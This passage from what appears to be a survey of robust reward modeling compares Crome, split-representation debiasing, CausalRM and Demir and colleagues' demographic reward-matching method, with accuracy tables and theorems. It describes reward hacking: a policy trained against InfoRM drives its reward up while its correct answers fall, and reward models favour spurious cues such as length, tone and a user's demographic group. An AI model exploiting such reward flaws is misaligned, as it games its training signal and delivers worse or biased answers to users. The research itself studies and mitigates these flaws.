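On RewardBench, Crome did better than RRM with all three base models and both types of reward model. For Gemma-2-9B, trained to compare two answers, accuracy was 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with Crome. Most of the gain came from reasoning and from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 74.7% to 87.1%. On difficult conversations, Crome was less accurate than RRM in three of the six comparisons, by up to 3.3 points.

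The robustness also extended to changes that the training did not cover. The same Gemma model was more accurate than the models it was compared with on 21 of the 23 changes in reWordBench. However, its accuracy fell by 19.8% from RewardBench to reWordBench, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Crome is therefore only slightly less sensitive to the changes than RRM, and much of its lead on the changed texts comes from higher overall accuracy.

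The researchers also tested best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. GPT-4 then compared Crome's choices with RRM's:

| N | Crome's choice better | RRM's choice better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.0% | 14.1% | 57.8% |
| 8 | 34.4% | 17.2% | 48.5% |
| 16 | 41.1% | 20.4% | 38.5% |
| 32 | 45.5% | 22.0% | 32.5% |

Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties, whatever the value of N. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, its advantage grew with N. These results are encouraging, but selecting from 32 answers is a much milder test than reinforcement learning, which can make rare flaws common.

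Crome needs no list of spurious features, as the paper claims, but it does need a correct list of qualities. If the model that writes the list counts thoroughness as a quality, the upgraded answers will tend to be longer, and length will help them win. The choice of that model may not be critical, since Crome still beat RRM on both benchmarks when the open model Gemma-3-27B replaced Gemini.

A theorem in the paper gives the claim some support. Suppose there are k causal and ℓ spurious attributes, each either present or absent, and the true reward depends only on the causal ones and their pairwise products. With m edited examples, the error in the learned reward includes a term proportional to √(log(k + ℓ)/m). Raising the number of attributes from 100 to 10,000 increases this term by only about 41%, so a large number of unknown spurious attributes adds little error.

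The theorem requires edits that change one quality and leave the others unchanged. It also assumes that the causal attributes don't affect the spurious ones, but this is often false in practice. For example, restoring "above sea level" to side B's argument makes it both more accurate and longer.

### Splitting the representation

A reward model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes a score from it. Some researchers try to split the representation into a part that the irrelevant attribute affects and a part that it doesn't, and compute the score from only the second. This is close to the theorem's requirement that an invariant judge use only X_Z^⊥, but it is hard to know whether the learned split is correct.

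*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves two theorems about when the data determine the right split. The first assumes that an invertible function produces each text from hidden variables, so the text reveals all of them. It also assumes that the developer has a measure S of the irrelevant attribute, such as response length. The variables to keep are those independent of S.

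The theorem's main condition is that S influences the other variables enough that every event that depends on them is more likely under one value of S than under another. Under this condition, a model that reproduces the joint distribution of texts and S recovers the variables to keep, up to an invertible relabelling. The proof is by contradiction. The recovered part must have the same distribution for every value of S, but if it contained any information about the other variables, the probability of some event in it would change with S.

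Independence from S is a demanding requirement, because anything correlated with the attribute is in the part to discard. If skilled debaters write confidently and also choose better evidence, the quality of the evidence is correlated with tone, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the method keeps it. The same problem arises in one of the paper's own experiments, where "Yes, you are right." appears more often in correct responses. Correctness is then not independent of the phrase, so the method may not keep it either.

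The second theorem requires several raters but no measure of the attribute. Each rater's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables, plus noise. If the variables and the weights vary enough, the data determine which variables all the raters use. These are the right variables to keep if every rater uses everything that matters and no irrelevant feature influences all the raters.

If one rater likes long answers, another likes lists and a third likes jargon, their ratings have only the real quality of the answers in common. But if all three also like a confident tone, the method will count confidence as quality. Many raters probably share the best-known biases, such as a preference for length, so the condition that raters have different biases may fail for the biases that matter most.

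Ng and colleagues tested the version with a measured attribute, using small language models from 2018 and 2019. They trained reward models on data with a strong shortcut and then varied how well the shortcut worked in the test data. The table shows the lowest accuracy at any level:

| Reward model | Phrase of agreement | Topic of a product review |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
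| Penalty of Wang and colleagues | 54% | 34% |
| Split representation | 63% | 60% |

The split representation clearly did better than the penalty here, though an accuracy of about 60% would be too low for most uses. The experiments did not include reinforcement learning.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tested a similar idea on larger models. Their method, CausalRM, also divides the representation into two parts. The score depends only on the first part, which a further term keeps as small as possible. A second network is trained to predict the raters' preferences from the second part, while the representation is trained to make this network fail. Together, the two parts must contain enough information to reconstruct the original representation.

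This may not separate quality from style. In biased data, length predicts preferences, so the training pushes information about length out of the second part. The need to reconstruct the original could then push that information into the first part, which determines the score. Telling a genuine quality from a shortcut in a single dataset requires an extra assumption, like those of Ng and colleagues, and the main text of the CausalRM paper doesn't provide one.

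The method nevertheless performed well. In one test, the researchers added the same opening phrase to 80% of the preferred training responses and 20% of the rejected ones, then added it at equal rates to both kinds of test response. Accuracy fell by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model but only 1.7 points for CausalRM, compared with training and testing on clean data.

They also used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. Before this training, the model answered 66.9% of them correctly. InfoRM, one of the methods they compared, compresses the representation without splitting it, and GoalRM trains the representation to distinguish good responses from bad ones.

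| Reward model | Accuracy on preference pairs | Correct answers after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM was only 1.8 points less accurate than the ordinary reward model on fixed pairs, but the model trained with it did almost 20 points worse than the one trained with the ordinary reward model. The reward continued to rise while the share of correct answers fell. On the harder of the two sets of problems, CausalRM was also 1.8 points less accurate than the ordinary reward model on pairs, yet produced the better model (56.1% correct against 50.1%). A developer therefore can't predict how well a reward model will perform under optimization from its accuracy on existing data.

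Yang and colleagues also report that CausalRM's average reward barely changed with the length of the answer. But they didn't vary the length of any given answer in this test, so the result shows independence rather than invariance.

### Matching rewards across two versions of a prompt

Demir and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged but change how they use it to train the model that writes the answers. They start with pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the person described is black or white, or female or male.

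They first showed that ordinary reinforcement learning makes the differences worse. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on prompts without any people in them, then trained it with GRPO, which compares 16 answers to the same prompt with one another. The answers became better overall, but their quality and tone came to depend more on the person's race or gender.

The reward model partly caused this, because it scored answers higher under the version of the prompt they were written for. This bonus, about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender, trains the model to tailor its answers to the group. The reward model also had a general preference of about 0.24 points for prompts about white or male people, but this has no effect under GRPO because it raises all 16 answers equally.

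A developer might try to make the average rewards equal by adding the loss ½(μ − μ′)², where μ and μ′ are the average rewards for answers to the two versions. Gradient descent on this loss lowers the higher average and raises the lower one, and changes them more when the gap is larger.

However, rewards for different prompts aren't on a common scale, because adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose the answers to men and women are equally good, but the reward model scores every answer to a woman half a point lower. The averages might be 2.0 for men and 1.5 for women. To make them equal, the language model would have to write worse answers for men or better ones for women, so the answers would no longer be equally good.

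Their preferred method therefore compares both sets of answers under the same prompt, using a simple program, τ, to swap words such as "she" and "he". If y is an answer to prompt x and y′ an answer to prompt x′, the loss is

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])².

In the example, both sets of answers now average 2.0 under the man's prompt and 1.5 under the woman's, so the loss is zero. If the answers to women really were worse by 0.4 points, both differences would be 0.4 points in size and the loss would be 0.16. The method also discourages tailoring, because if each set of answers scores higher under its own prompt, both differences are positive and training reduces them.

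Two simpler alternatives had clear weaknesses. The first trained the model to predict similar next words under both versions of the prompt. The resulting model described the job of a "male change management executive" in terms of strategy and risk, but gave the female executive responsibility for gender inclusion. The second averaged each answer's reward over the two prompts, so an answer with rewards of 10 and 2 beats one with 5 and 5, even though its reward depends much more on the group.

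Three language models judged the results on substance, tone, assumptions about the person's abilities, and unnecessary comments about race or gender. Ordinary training scored lowest on all four. The preferred method had the highest overall score and kept most of the gain in general quality. The judges agreed only modestly after allowing for chance, so individual scores are unreliable, though the averages cover many prompts.

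None of the methods made the model as invariant as it had been before reinforcement learning. On DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions about people, the gap between groups grew under every method. The loss compares only average rewards, so two sets of answers could satisfy it and still differ in substance. The experiments tested only the two attributes used in training, not transfer to others such as age or religion.

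### Exempting cases where the attribute matters

Sometimes an answer should depend on the person's race or gender. Demir and colleagues therefore divided their 2,582 pairs of prompts into three groups:

| Label | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answers should be equivalent | 1,737 | cooking instructions |
| The answers should differ | 379 | a list of notable female or male filmmakers |
| Either is acceptable | 466 | advice before a blind date |

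A language model assigned the labels, following a policy the researchers developed with experts. The researchers acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree with such labels.

In a further experiment, they trained on a mixture of prompts and applied the matching loss only to pairs whose answers should be equivalent. All other prompts kept the ordinary reward. A developer could treat tone in debates the same way, requiring invariance when only the wording changes but not when a debater claims more certainty than the evidence supports.

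The exemption partly worked. On prompts whose answers should differ, answer quality stayed close to its original level, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it. But on a multiple-choice test, the model trained with the preferred method gave fewer correct answers to questions that called for treating groups differently. The gap on DiscrimEval also ended up as large as under ordinary training.
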